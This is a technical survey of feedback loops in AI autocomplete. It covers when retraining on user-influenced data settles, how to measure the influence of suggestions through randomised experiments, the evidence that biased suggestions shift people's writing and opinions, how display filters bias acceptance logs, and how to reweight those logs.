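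The guarantee requires no conditions on users, but it does require one on the loss. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives a bounded, non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. A neural network's training loss is non-convex, so neither paper guarantees a stable mixture of language models.

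The guarantees are more useful for a display filter, which can be a simple logistic regression. The follow-up gives an algorithm that needs roughly $d\log(1/\tau)$ deployments, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\tau$ is the permitted gap from stability. For a filter with a dozen weights and a gap of 0.01, that is a few dozen deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A model with a billion parameters would need billions, and the follow-up proves that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when $\tau$ is small. If $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is at most 1, the company can dispense with the randomness, because averaging the parameters of the mixture the algorithm finds gives a single stable model.

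### A signal that does not depend on the model

Hardt assumes something specific about what people do, instead of limiting how strongly they react. Part of their behaviour, the stable signal $s$, is the same whichever model they use. The rest is proportional to the model's score $h$, and the feedback strength $b$ is the constant of proportionality. When people use model $h_t$, their behaviour in context $x$ is $s(x)+b\,h_t(x)$. Retraining fits that behaviour exactly, so

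$$h_{t+1} = s + b\,h_t$$

The model stops changing when $h = s + bh$, which gives the fixed point

$$h_{PS} = \frac{s}{1-b}$$

Each round multiplies the remaining error by $b$, so the loop settles if $b$ lies between −1 and 1.

With squared loss, "behaviour" means the average outcome. For a choice between two options, the same equations hold with log loss if scores and behaviour are log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a score of 0 means 50% and a positive score means more. Suppose people choosing between phrasings A and B on their own pick A with log-odds of 0.4, or about 60% of the time. A company starts with a neutral model and retrains it repeatedly.

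| Feedback $b$ | Model's score for A, round by round | Stable score | Stable probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, … | 0.27 | 57% |
| 0 | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, … | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, … | 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0, 0.4, 0.76, 1.08, … | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, … | none | rises towards 100% |

With $b = 0.5$, suppose 60% of people choose A in the first log. The next model favours A, which adds 0.2 to their log-odds of choosing it and raises the share to 65% in the following log. Each later increment is half the one before, so the log-odds approach 0.8. With $b = 0.9$, the same initial preference grows until nearly everyone chooses A. In both cases, as in the email example, the stable model's probabilities are correct.

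The stable score therefore keeps the direction of the signal but not its size. If $b$ is the same in every context, retraining multiplies every score by the same constant, $1/(1-b)$. The contexts in which people favour A stay in the same order, from strongest preference to weakest, but the preferences all grow or all shrink. An engineer who sees a stable 69% cannot tell whether people would choose A 69% of the time without the model, or would choose it 60% of the time and the model's influence adds the rest. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of $b$, which successive models can in principle provide.

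At $b = 1$, the score rises by 0.4 every round without limit. When $b > 1$, the formula still gives a fixed point, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. With $b = 1.2$, the fixed point is −2, which corresponds to a 12% chance of A and reverses people's own preference. From a neutral start, the score for A moves away from this point and keeps growing.

Hardt extends the result to more than two options using softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. If people on their own give three phrasings scores of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, they choose them 47%, 32% and 21% of the time. With $b=0.5$ the stable scores are twice as large, and the shares become 61%, 27% and 12%. The ranking stays the same, but the least popular phrasing loses almost half its use. The equations also allow one phrasing's score to influence the use of another. A matrix $B$ then replaces $b$, and the fixed point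 is $(I-B)^{-1}s$. The loop can still settle, but the fixed point may not point in the direction of $s$.

For this kind of response and squared loss, the 2020 factor $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ corresponds to the size of $b$, so in both theories the loop settles when that size is below 1, if no old data is used. Hardt adds a formula for where the loop settles, which also helps explain when training on old data can make a loop settle. With squared loss, training on the average of the last two datasets, as Khorsandi and colleagues propose, lets the loop settle for $b$ between −2 and 1, rather than only between −1 and 1. Averaging therefore helps when the loop overshoots (negative $b$), but it does not raise the limit for a loop that reinforces itself (positive $b$), which is the likelier case when people accept what a model suggests.

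### Controlling strong feedback

Hardt gives two ways to make a loop settle when $b$ is 1 or more. One is to add a penalty $\delta h^2$ to the squared loss, which pulls every score towards zero. The update and its fixed point become

$$h_{t+1}=\frac{s+b\,h_t}{1+\delta} \qquad\qquad h_\delta=\frac{s}{1+\delta-b}$$

The loop now settles if the size of $b$ is below $1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty makes it settle however strong the feedback is. Engineers normally add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it limits the model's influence on its own future data.

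Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra penalties can remove the meaningful equilibria, and the formula gives an example. When $s=0.4$, $b=2$ and $\delta=4$, the penalised loop settles at about 0.13. The stable point of the original problem is −0.4, so the penalty has replaced it with a point of the opposite sign. The penalised model is wrong if the aim of retraining is to find the model that best fits the data it induces. But if the aim is to learn what people prefer, the penalised model has the right sign and the original stable point does not.

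Hardt proves this result for squared loss only. With log loss, a penalty makes the update nonlinear, but a short calculation covers the choice between A and B. The probability changes by at most a quarter of any change in log-odds, so when $b$ is positive, a penalty of $b/8$ or more is enough to make the loop settle. With $s=0.4$, $b=2$ and $\delta=0.25$, the score settles at about 0.32, on the correct side of zero. The model is then stable for the penalised loss, but its probabilities are no longer correct, since it gives A a probability of 58% while 74% of its users choose A.

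The other method is normalisation: after each round, the company rescales the whole set of scores to have length 1 and deploys the result. This discards size deliberately and keeps direction. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the deployed scores and the stable signal, then $\tan(\varphi/2)$ shrinks by a factor of at least

$$\frac{b}{\lVert s\rVert+b}$$

in each round, where $\lVert s\rVert$ is the length of the signal. The factor is below 1 for every positive $b$, so the scores converge to the direction of the signal unless they start exactly opposite to it. Hardt's illustration is a platform where 90% of a click comes from the display ranking and 10% from the quality of the item. Optimisation still settles on quality eventually. In the normalised loop the factor would be 0.9, and a model that starts at right angles to the signal would need about 22 rounds to get within 12 degrees of it.

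Normalisation suits a system that only has to rank alternatives, such as which of five completions to show first, but not one that must decide whether to show anything. Cursor's illustrative 25% threshold requires a correct probability as well as a correct order. A model that writes by sampling words also needs probabilities.

### Mixing fresh text with the model's own

As the last section explained, the loop recovers both the direction and the size of people's preferences when a fixed share of each training set is text that does not depend on the model. Hardt also shows that if a fraction $\lambda$ of each training set comes from the latest model, every round multiplies the error by $\lambda$. If 10% of the text does not depend on the model, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and 22 rounds reduce the error to about a tenth of its initial size.

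The fresh share does not even have to stay constant. If $\lambda_t$ is the fraction from the model in round $t$, always above zero, the loop forgets its starting model exactly when

$$\sum_{t}(1-\lambda_t)=\infty$$

This condition holds if the fresh share falls in proportion to $1/t$, but not if it falls in proportion to $1/t^2$. If there is no fresh text and we ignore sampling error, the model stays where it began.

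Companies often keep old data and add to it. Suppose each round adds $r$ units of fresh text and $g$ units of the model's own text to a pool that never loses anything. Hardt shows that the error then falls only as a power of the number of rounds:

$$\text{error after } t \text{ rounds} \;\propto\; t^{-r/(r+g)}$$

If half of each addition is fresh, reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. If only 10% is fresh, it takes $10^{10}$ times as many. The old data that reduce overshooting therefore also prolong the effect of the early models' mistakes. In an autocomplete product, the fresh share may be smaller than it looks, since text typed after reading a suggestion is not independent of the model.

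### How well autocomplete fits the assumptions

A constant $b$ means that raising a score from 3 to 4 influences people as much as raising it from 0 to 1. Ghost text is unlikely to work this way, because the user sees either a suggestion or nothing. Raising a score has no effect unless it changes what is on the screen, and the effect may be large when the score passes the cut-off for showing a suggestion. Hardt allows some nonlinear responses, but the engineer has to know the shape of the response and choose a loss to match. The influence of a suggestion presumably also levels off, since some people will never write A. That would stop scores from growing without limit when $b$ is above 1, although the loop could then have several stable points.

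Feedback probably varies between contexts too. A programmer using an unfamiliar library may follow suggestions more readily than one writing routine code in a familiar project. Hardt's analysis covers this case, with the fixed point $s(x)/(1-b(x))$, but the stable scores may not preserve the order of preferences. Suppose the signal is 0.4 in one context, where $b$ is 0.5, and 0.6 in another, where $b$ is zero. The stable scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the weaker preference gets the higher score. With squared loss, a heavy penalty reduces the distortion. At $\delta=9$ the scores become 0.042 and 0.060, which restores the order.

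Exact minimisation is a less troublesome assumption. If each update moves the model only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the best fit, the error shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta(1-b)$, so the loop settles more slowly but at the same fixed point. For linear models with squared loss, Hardt also proves that taking one gradient step per example reaches the fixed point if the steps shrink suitably, while steps of constant size leave the model fluctuating nearby. Limited capacity is a more serious departure, because the best fit then shifts whenever deployment changes how often each context arises.

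Display filters violate the condition that every case must remain in the data. Once a filter or a cautious model removes a suggestion, the log gains no further evidence about $s$ or $b$ for it, so its score depends on how the model generalizes from other cases.

The stable signal also has to stay constant or nearly constant. Programming languages and libraries change whether or not anyone uses autocomplete. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies the case where the model does not influence a share $a$ of its training data. This share reduces the contraction factor to $(1-a)\varepsilon L/\gamma$, so retraining can still converge when the rest of the data is more sensitive to the model. But outside changes move the stable point, and retraining has to follow it.

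Strong feedback makes a moving stable score much harder to track. If the signal for A rises by 0.01 per round, Hardt's update eventually lags the stable score by $0.01/(1-b)^2$. This gap is a negligible 0.04 when $b=0.5$, but it grows to 1 when $b=0.9$, which is 2.5 times people's initial preference of 0.4.

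## How strongly do suggestions change what people write and accept?

At a feedback strength $b$ of 0.5, retraining doubles people's preferences in log-odds, and at 0.9 it multiplies them by ten. To predict where its retraining loop will settle, a company has to measure how strongly its model influences people. It cannot calculate the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ from acceptance logs, because $\varepsilon$ depends on every possible pair of models and the logs cover only the models people used. If nothing else changed between two releases, their logs give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, but an untried pair could always give a higher value. Feedback strength is more practical to measure, because a company can estimate it for one class of contexts at a time, such as the closing lines of emails or calls to a particular library.

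An ordinary log is not enough to estimate $b$ either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang) proves this for any model whose score is a fixed function of the context. More data of the same kind cannot separate people's own preferences from the model's influence, because the same context always gets the same score.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also simulated the problem, using census data on income and a linear model whose predictions influenced the outcomes. A second model, given both the personal characteristics and the first model's predictions, attributed the whole outcome to the predictions. When a new model replaced the first, the second model made larger errors than a version given only the personal characteristics. Adding a small amount of random noise to the first model's predictions was enough for the second model to separate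 the two influences.

### Randomising what people see

The simplest way to add such noise to autocomplete is to withhold suggestions at random. The editor generates a suggestion as usual, hides it in, say, 5% of cases, and logs what it would have shown. Suppose the model's score for phrasing A is 0.8 in log-odds, and people write A 69% of the time when they see it suggested and 60% when the editor hides it. Their log-odds are then 0.8 and 0.4. If hiding the suggestion has the same effect as a neutral score of 0,

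$$b = \frac{0.8-0.4}{0.8-0} = 0.5$$

With 1,000 hidden suggestions and 19,000 visible ones, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.34 to 0.66 if the cases are independent. Repeated observations of the same people would widen it.

Treating a hidden suggestion as a neutral score is a strong assumption, since ghost text looks the same whether the model is barely confident or almost certain. The design also assumes that one suggestion does not affect what a person does at the next. But someone whose suggestion is hidden may still be working on a paragraph that earlier suggestions influenced, so the comparison measures only the immediate effect. Withholding all suggestions from some people would measure more of the effect, but they could still be influenced through files they share with colleagues who see suggestions.

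A display cut-off can sometimes substitute for randomisation. Copilot's old filter showed a suggestion scoring 15.1% but hid one scoring 14.9%, although the two contexts could be almost identical. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that such jumps can identify the model's influence if that influence adds to the effect of the context and everything else varies smoothly. For a filter, the estimate applies mainly near the cut-off, among the suggestions people are least likely to accept.

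Another design randomises which of two equivalent completions the editor shows, such as "Kind regards" and "Best wishes", or two library calls that do the same job. Everyone sees a suggestion, so the distraction of reading one is the same in both groups. Let $p_A$ be the share of people who write A after seeing A, and $p_B$ the share who write A after seeing B. If the model shows A with probability $q$, the overall share who write A is

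$$p_B + (p_A-p_B)\,q$$

This has the same form as Hardt's response, with a signal of $p_B$ and a feedback strength of $b = p_A - p_B$. If $p_A$ is 70% and $p_B$ is 50%, then $b = 0.2$, and retraining on everything people write settles where the model shows A 62.5% of the time. Here $b$ relates probabilities instead of log-odds, but the two versions agree at the stable point.

The calculation assumes the editor samples suggestions in proportion to the model's probabilities. If the editor always shows the more likely completion, the same 20-point difference becomes a jump when $q$ passes 50%, and no single $b$ describes it. The two completions should also be equally correct and about equally long. Otherwise, some users get worse suggestions, and the result partly reflects people rejecting errors or saving keystrokes.

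Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, varied whether people writing reviews saw positive or negative suggestions. The sentiment of the suggestions affected the sentiment of the reviews. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it could not show what people would have written unaided.

### Comparing successive models

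A company that has already retrained its model several times may be able to estimate $b$ without a new experiment. Hardt derives the method from the retraining rule $h_{t+1} = s + b\,h_t$. The next round gives $h_{t+2} = s + b\,h_{t+1}$, and subtracting one equation from the other removes the unknown signal:

$$h_{t+2}-h_{t+1} = b\,(h_{t+1}-h_t) \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{h_{t+2}-h_{t+1}}{h_{t+1}-h_t}$$

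Suppose three successive models give A scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The score rises by 0.4 and then by 0.2, so $b = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. The signal is $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4$, and the scores will approach $0.4/(1-0.5) = 0.8$. The company can deploy a score of 0.8 without waiting for retraining to reach it. The formula also works when the loop diverges, since it needs only two changes in the score. If training includes a penalty $\delta$, the engineer multiplies the ratio by $1+\delta$.

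If there are scores for many contexts and $b is the same in all of them, the engineer can estimate $b$ as a regression slope. This slope is the sum of the products of each context's first and second changes, divided by the sum of the squared first changes. If $b$ varies, the engineer can calculate the ratio separately in each context. If the scores influence one another, the unknown is a matrix, and estimating it requires more data. Ten such scores would need at least twelve successive models.

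Sampling error is a problem once the loop has nearly settled. If it shifts each new score by about 0.02, the resulting error in $b$ is about 0.07 when the first change is 0.4, but almost 0.6 when that change is 0.05. The formula therefore works best soon after a large change to the model.

More seriously, people's own preferences may change between releases. Suppose the model has no influence, but a new version of a library makes phrasing A more popular, raising the signal from 0.4 to 0.6. The scores are again 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the formula gives $b = 0.5$ and a limit of 0.8, when the true values are 0 and 0.6. Drift can also hide real influence. If $b$ is 0.5 and the signal falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the scores are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, and the formula gives $b = 0$. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates $b$ when the signal or the feedback varies over time, without further information about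 how they vary.

Running two models side by side removes much of this problem. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to models with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, then fits a new model to each group's data. Any change in the signal affects both groups equally, so it cancels when the company subtracts one new score from the other. If the new scores are 0.6 and 0.7, the difference has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1, so $b = 0.5$. Microsoft already assigns users this way in live trials of Copilot models, but it would also have to fit a separate model to each group's data.

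### Detecting drift that the model causes

Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when incoming data change, without identifying the cause. Auto-induced distributional shift is the part of the change that the model's own behaviour causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for it called CheckerBoard. The test replaces the model's predictions for part of the incoming data with an arbitrary pattern. The pattern divides a feature's range into regions, gives every case in a region the same prediction, and swaps the predictions after a fixed number of cases. If, after each swap, cases become more common in the regions that now receive a particular prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. A Mann–Whitney rank test compares the changes.

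An autocomplete company might favour one of two equivalent libraries in half of all projects, swap the halves every few weeks, and track how often each library appears. This would detect changes in the contexts people reach, which the formula for $b$ ignores. But it would not measure $b$, and the company would have to override its model's choices.

Gower-Winter and colleagues evaluated the test on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Longer intervals between swaps made weak feedback easier to detect, because its effects had time to accumulate. Detection became less reliable as the deployed model handled more of the cases, leaving fewer for the pattern. In settings without feedback, the test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, despite a nominal significance level of 1%. A company would therefore want to confirm an alarm with a randomised trial.

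### Experiments on what people write

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) tested the withholding design on a phone keyboard. Each of 109 people wrote captions for 12 images, producing 1,308 captions. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of each person's captions and none for another four. For the remaining four, it showed suggestions only when the model's confidence passed a threshold, set so that they appeared about half the time. The study counted a word as predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard showed any.

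| Suggestions | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Total words | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 | 55% |
| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 | 57% |
| Always shown | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 | 61% |

Captions written with constant suggestions had about 1.1 fewer unpredictable words each (95% interval 0.7 to 1.6). They may also have had more predictable words, but that difference could be due to chance. Hiding the less confident half of the suggestions did not clearly restore the lost words, which weakens the case for using a display filter to limit a model's influence.

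The shorter captions suggest that people sometimes skipped words. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" and tap it, leaving out "green". Arnold and colleagues found at least one place where this could have happened in 69% of the captions written without suggestions. An acceptance log would record the tap on "tennis" but not the missing adjective. The researchers caution against assuming effects of the same size in commercial products, because captioning is an unusual task and their keyboard was simplified.

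Longer suggestions can change the argument as well as the wording. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue that social media is either good or bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word with the Tab key. Independent judges classified each sentence, and the researchers scored it from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good).

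Unaided writers were slightly critical, with 38% of their sentences negative and 28% positive, an average of −0.10. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 in the direction of its suggestions. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, which suggests that some accepted suggestions to save time. But it was still 0.20 among those who spent four to six minutes.

Jakesch and colleagues did not estimate $b$, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The two assisted groups ended 0.58 apart. In a sample of the suggestions, 86% of complete sentences supported the intended view and 8% were balanced, so the two models' own averages were about 1.6 to 1.7 apart. Dividing 0.58 by that gap gives a feedback strength of about 0.35. Suggestions that finished a sentence the writer had begun were less one-sided, and using those instead gives about 0.47 to 0.67. If a company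 retrained on everything people wrote and feedback stayed at 0.35, the loop would move their average opinion from −0.10 to −0.15. At 0.67, it would reach −0.30. These estimates come from deliberately extreme models and a single short task, so they indicate only that substantial feedback is possible.

A different kind of task gives a similar value. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.72% of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of those where it matched. If people were equally willing to switch in either direction, an AI answer of "sad" instead of "happy" would raise the chance of a final "sad" by about 32 percentage points, a feedback strength of 0.32. Unlike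 most autocomplete users, these people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Larger experiments have since found the effect on opinions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. Both their writing and their answers to a later survey moved towards the AI's position. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or explaining it afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

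### Effects on later acceptance

A model can affect its next training set by changing the text people write now, or by changing which suggestions they accept later. The experiments give good evidence of the first effect and only indirect evidence of the second. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 45% of people who had used an assistant that favoured social media later said that social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written unaided. People also accepted more suggestions when the suggestions matched their own views. Together these findings imply that a model could raise its own acceptance rate by changing users' opinions.

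Neither finding establishes that chain of events. The researchers asked about people's prior opinions only at the end, to avoid committing them to a view beforehand, and the assistant slightly influenced the answers. Some of the link between agreement and acceptance could therefore come from people adopting views they had just inserted. A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups different assistants for a period, then show both groups the same suggestions and compare their acceptance rates. Without such measurements, theorists have to assume how far preferences shift. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' preferences move an assumed, fixed fraction of the way towards the AI's typical output in every round.

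Acceptance logs can also contain no sign of the influence. About a quarter of the assisted writers in the 2023 experiment accepted no suggestions. In the more recent experiments, even people who used none of the suggested text moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, according to press coverage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. Their logs would contain only rejections. If these people later wrote something closer to that position, an engineer might count that text as independent evidence of what users prefer.

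None of these experiments involved code, so they provide no estimate of $b$ for code completion. Microsoft's published Copilot trials compare how often people accept, dismiss and retain suggestions from different models, but do not measure what programmers would have written without suggestions. Hardt derives the two-step formula without applying it to data from a product. Feedback in code probably varies a great deal between contexts. A suggestion can change little when only one continuation will compile and pass the tests, but much more when the programmer is choosing a variable name, a library or the structure of a new function. Equivalent completions are also easiest to randomise when programmers are making those choices.

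### Performative power

Suppose a company knows how strongly people respond to one change. It may also want to know how far it could move them with any change open to it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define that quantity as

$$P = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,d\big(z_i,\,z_i^{f}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, $z_i$ is what user $i$ does now, $z_i^{f}$ is what the same user would do if the company took action $f$, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. Performative power is the largest change, averaged over users, that any available action would produce. Sensitivity instead measures change per unit of movement in the parameters.

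Any single experiment gives a lower bound on $P$, because the most effective action moves people at least as far as the one tested. In the withholding example, hiding suggestions lowered the share who wrote A from 69% to 60%. If the distance is the change in each person's probability of writing A, the company's performative power is at least 0.09.

Hardt and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what a company can gain by steering people instead of fitting a model to existing data. The fitted model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most $4L_zP$, where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the email example, a company with a neutral model could change the chance of "Kind regards" by at most 0.1, so $P$ is 0.1. Since $L_z$ is 1, the limit is 0.4, but replacing the ordinary model with the optimal one reduced the risk by only 0.011. Steering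 can therefore bring little benefit when $P$ is very small, and may bring little even when $P$ is large.

An outside investigator can estimate a lower bound on a system's power without knowing the company's objective or how its model works. For systems that display several options, Hardt and colleagues propose measuring how much less often people choose the top item when it swaps places with the second. That drop is a lower bound provided the company could make the same swap for everyone and one person's display does not affect another's choices. The method suits keyboards and editors that list several completions. A single piece of ghost text has no second position to compare, so the investigator would have to hide or replace the suggestion.

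## What do acceptance logs leave out, and can it be recovered?

An acceptance log records how people reacted to the suggestions they saw, but not how they would have reacted to suggestions that a filter hid or the model never generated. An engineer who wants to show more suggestions, or different ones, needs that missing information. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 31% of the completions JetBrains' model generated reached the screen, and that users accepted 31% of those. About one in ten generated completions was therefore accepted, and more than two-thirds got no reaction because users never saw them.

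Logs are incomplete even for suggestions that were shown. A rejection shows that the user did not take the text at that moment, but not what text they would have taken. It may not reflect a judgement of the text at all. Copilot's logs in 2022 counted a rejection whenever the user kept typing, so a programmer who never looked at the ghost text appeared the same as one who read it and disliked it. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much this matters, using a study in which 21 programmers reviewed 1,096 suggestions and labelled what they had been doing when each one appeared. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of a model predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary logs contain no such labels, and knowing which suggestions they had accepted may have influenced how the programmers labelled them.

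Later behaviour can fill some of the gaps in acceptance logs, because people keep editing whether or not they see a suggestion. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, describe a Copilot model that predicts where in a file the programmer will want to edit next. They rewarded each prediction according to how close it came to where the cursor actually went, and penalised unnecessary jumps, so training needed no acceptances. This works well for predicting what people do unaided, although it cannot identify a suggestion that someone would have welcomed but would not have thought of.

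### How a filter can confirm its own mistakes

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Suppose a filter hides any type of suggestion that users accept less than 15% of the time, and the company first checks each type after 20 showings. A type with a true acceptance rate of 30% has a 3.5% chance of getting two or fewer acceptances in those 20 showings. The filter would then hide it, and with no new data the low estimate would never be corrected. Among 1,000 such types, the first check would hide about 35, and later checks could only hide more. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a bad type that stays on the screen keeps collecting rejections.

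Real filters generalise, so a hidden kind of suggestion may return if users accept similar ones. But generalising can also make the error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example about a single yes-or-no outcome. In autocomplete terms, suppose 90% of suggestions are long, 10% are short, and users would accept all of them. The filter has one parameter, which cannot be negative. Increasing it raises the score of short suggestions and lowers the score of long ones by the same amount. The filter hides anything scoring below 50%. If the log covered every suggestion, the best value would be zero, and both kinds would score 50% and appear. But if the parameter starts even slightly above zero, long suggestions are hidden and disappear from the log. The log then contains only accepted short suggestions, so retraining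 pushes the parameter to its maximum, as far as possible from the best value. The filter alone causes this error, since users' behaviour never changes in the example.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the first cut-off is too strict, and no update accepts a case that the previous rule rejected, then retraining never reaches the best rule, however large the log. This holds even when the best rule is also a cut-off. Many standard learning algorithms update in this way once they make no errors on the data they can see. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applicants, a bank that started by lending only to people with credit scores above about 650 learned almost useless rules from their repayments.

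Valdrighi and colleagues propose a partial repair. For each hidden case, the engineer sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of a positive outcome, based on similar labeled cases, and trains against the worst possibility within those limits. In simulated lending, this method came closer to the stable model than any alternative they tried. Reusing data from earlier rounds, which can speed up convergence when every label is visible, made almost no difference. The limits depend on how much the chance of a positive outcome can differ between similar cases, which a company cannot learn from filtered data alone. In one experiment, they estimated this from a small group of applicants accepted at random. An autocomplete company would similarly have to show a few suggestions that its filter would normally hide.

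### Predicting acceptance from the log

Mozannar and colleagues trained an acceptance predictor on two weeks of Copilot use by 535 Microsoft programmers. The log contained 168,807 shown suggestions and 33,523 acceptances, a rate of 19.9% (they report 21.4%). The predictor's inputs included the surrounding code, the suggestion's length, Copilot's confidence and the user's last five actions. Its AUC was 0.780, meaning it scored a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one 78% of the time.

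They then calculated what would have happened if the predictor had hidden the least promising suggestions. It could have hidden 25.3% of them, and users had rejected 94.7% of those. For about half of these, the predictor could have made the decision before Copilot generated anything. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9%, of which users had rejected 91.3%.

Users rejected 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data, which makes these percentages less impressive. The aggressive setting would wrongly hide about a fifth of all accepted suggestions and raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. It is too high partly because their formula treats the percentage of lost acceptances as a share of accepted suggestions, when it is a share of shown ones.

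The calculation also uses people's reactions recorded while the new filter was off. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the calculation cannot show whether programmers would become more productive, and that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful. Copilot already had its 15% filter in 2022, so their log may contain only suggestions that had already passed a filter.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CSAP, a predictor trained on about 66,000 interactions from 113 developers at one technology company. CSAP was right 97.3% of the time, but the developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten in the test data, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. The filter the company was already using was right only 57.4% of the time on the same data. On a test set with equal numbers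 of acceptances and rejections, CSAP scored 92.2%. It would have hidden about 14% of the suggestions that developers accepted.

CSAP's two most useful inputs were the editor version, which tracked the suggestion model's version, and the share of suggestions the developer had accepted in the past week. Both result from earlier deployments. A developer who has just rejected a run of poor suggestions gets lower scores for the next few days, even if a better model has since arrived. If the filter then hides the better model's suggestions, the developer cannot accept them and raise the scores again.

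JetBrains switches off its old filters while it collects data, so that new filters aren't trained on their output. This gives unbiased labels, but de Moor and colleagues report that it seriously harms users' experience, which keeps the training set small.

### Reweighting the log

If the editor makes some of its choices about what to show at random and records the probabilities, an engineer can estimate how a different display rule would have performed without deploying it. This method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each event by one divided by its propensity, which is the probability that the old system would show what it did.

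Take a log of 1,000 events in which the editor showed a long completion with probability 10% and a short one otherwise. It showed the long one 100 times, and users accepted 25 of those. To estimate the acceptance rate if every completion were long, count each accepted long completion ten times, because each one represents ten events in which the editor could have shown it:

$$\frac{25 \times 10}{1000} = 0.25$$

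The standard error of this estimate is about 0.049. If the editor had shown the long completion in all 1,000 events, it would have been 0.014. Reaching the same precision by weighting would take 13,000 events.

Here, the engineer could simply have divided 25 by 100. The weights become necessary when the propensity varies with the context. Suppose half the events occur in routine code, where the editor shows long completions 18% of the time and users accept 30% of them. The other half occur in unfamiliar code, where it shows them 2% of the time and users accept 10%. The log then has 90 long completions in routine code, with 27 acceptances, and 10 in unfamiliar code, with one. The raw acceptance rate is 28%, but the rate with long completions everywhere would be 20%. Weighting recovers it:

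$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{27}{0.18}+\frac{1}{0.02}\right) = \frac{150+50}{1000} = 0.20$$

A quarter of this estimate comes from a single keypress. Small propensities make the method noisy for this reason.

The general formula, for a new rule that would show $\pi(x_i)$ in context $x_i$, is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{p_i}\,r_i$$

where $a_i$ is what the editor showed, $p_i$ is its propensity, and $r_i$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the old choice matches the new rule and 0 when it does not, so events where they differ drop out.

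An acceptance predictor can reduce the noise. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start from the predicted reward $\hat r$ for what the new rule would show, and use the weights only to correct the prediction's errors:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{p_i}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

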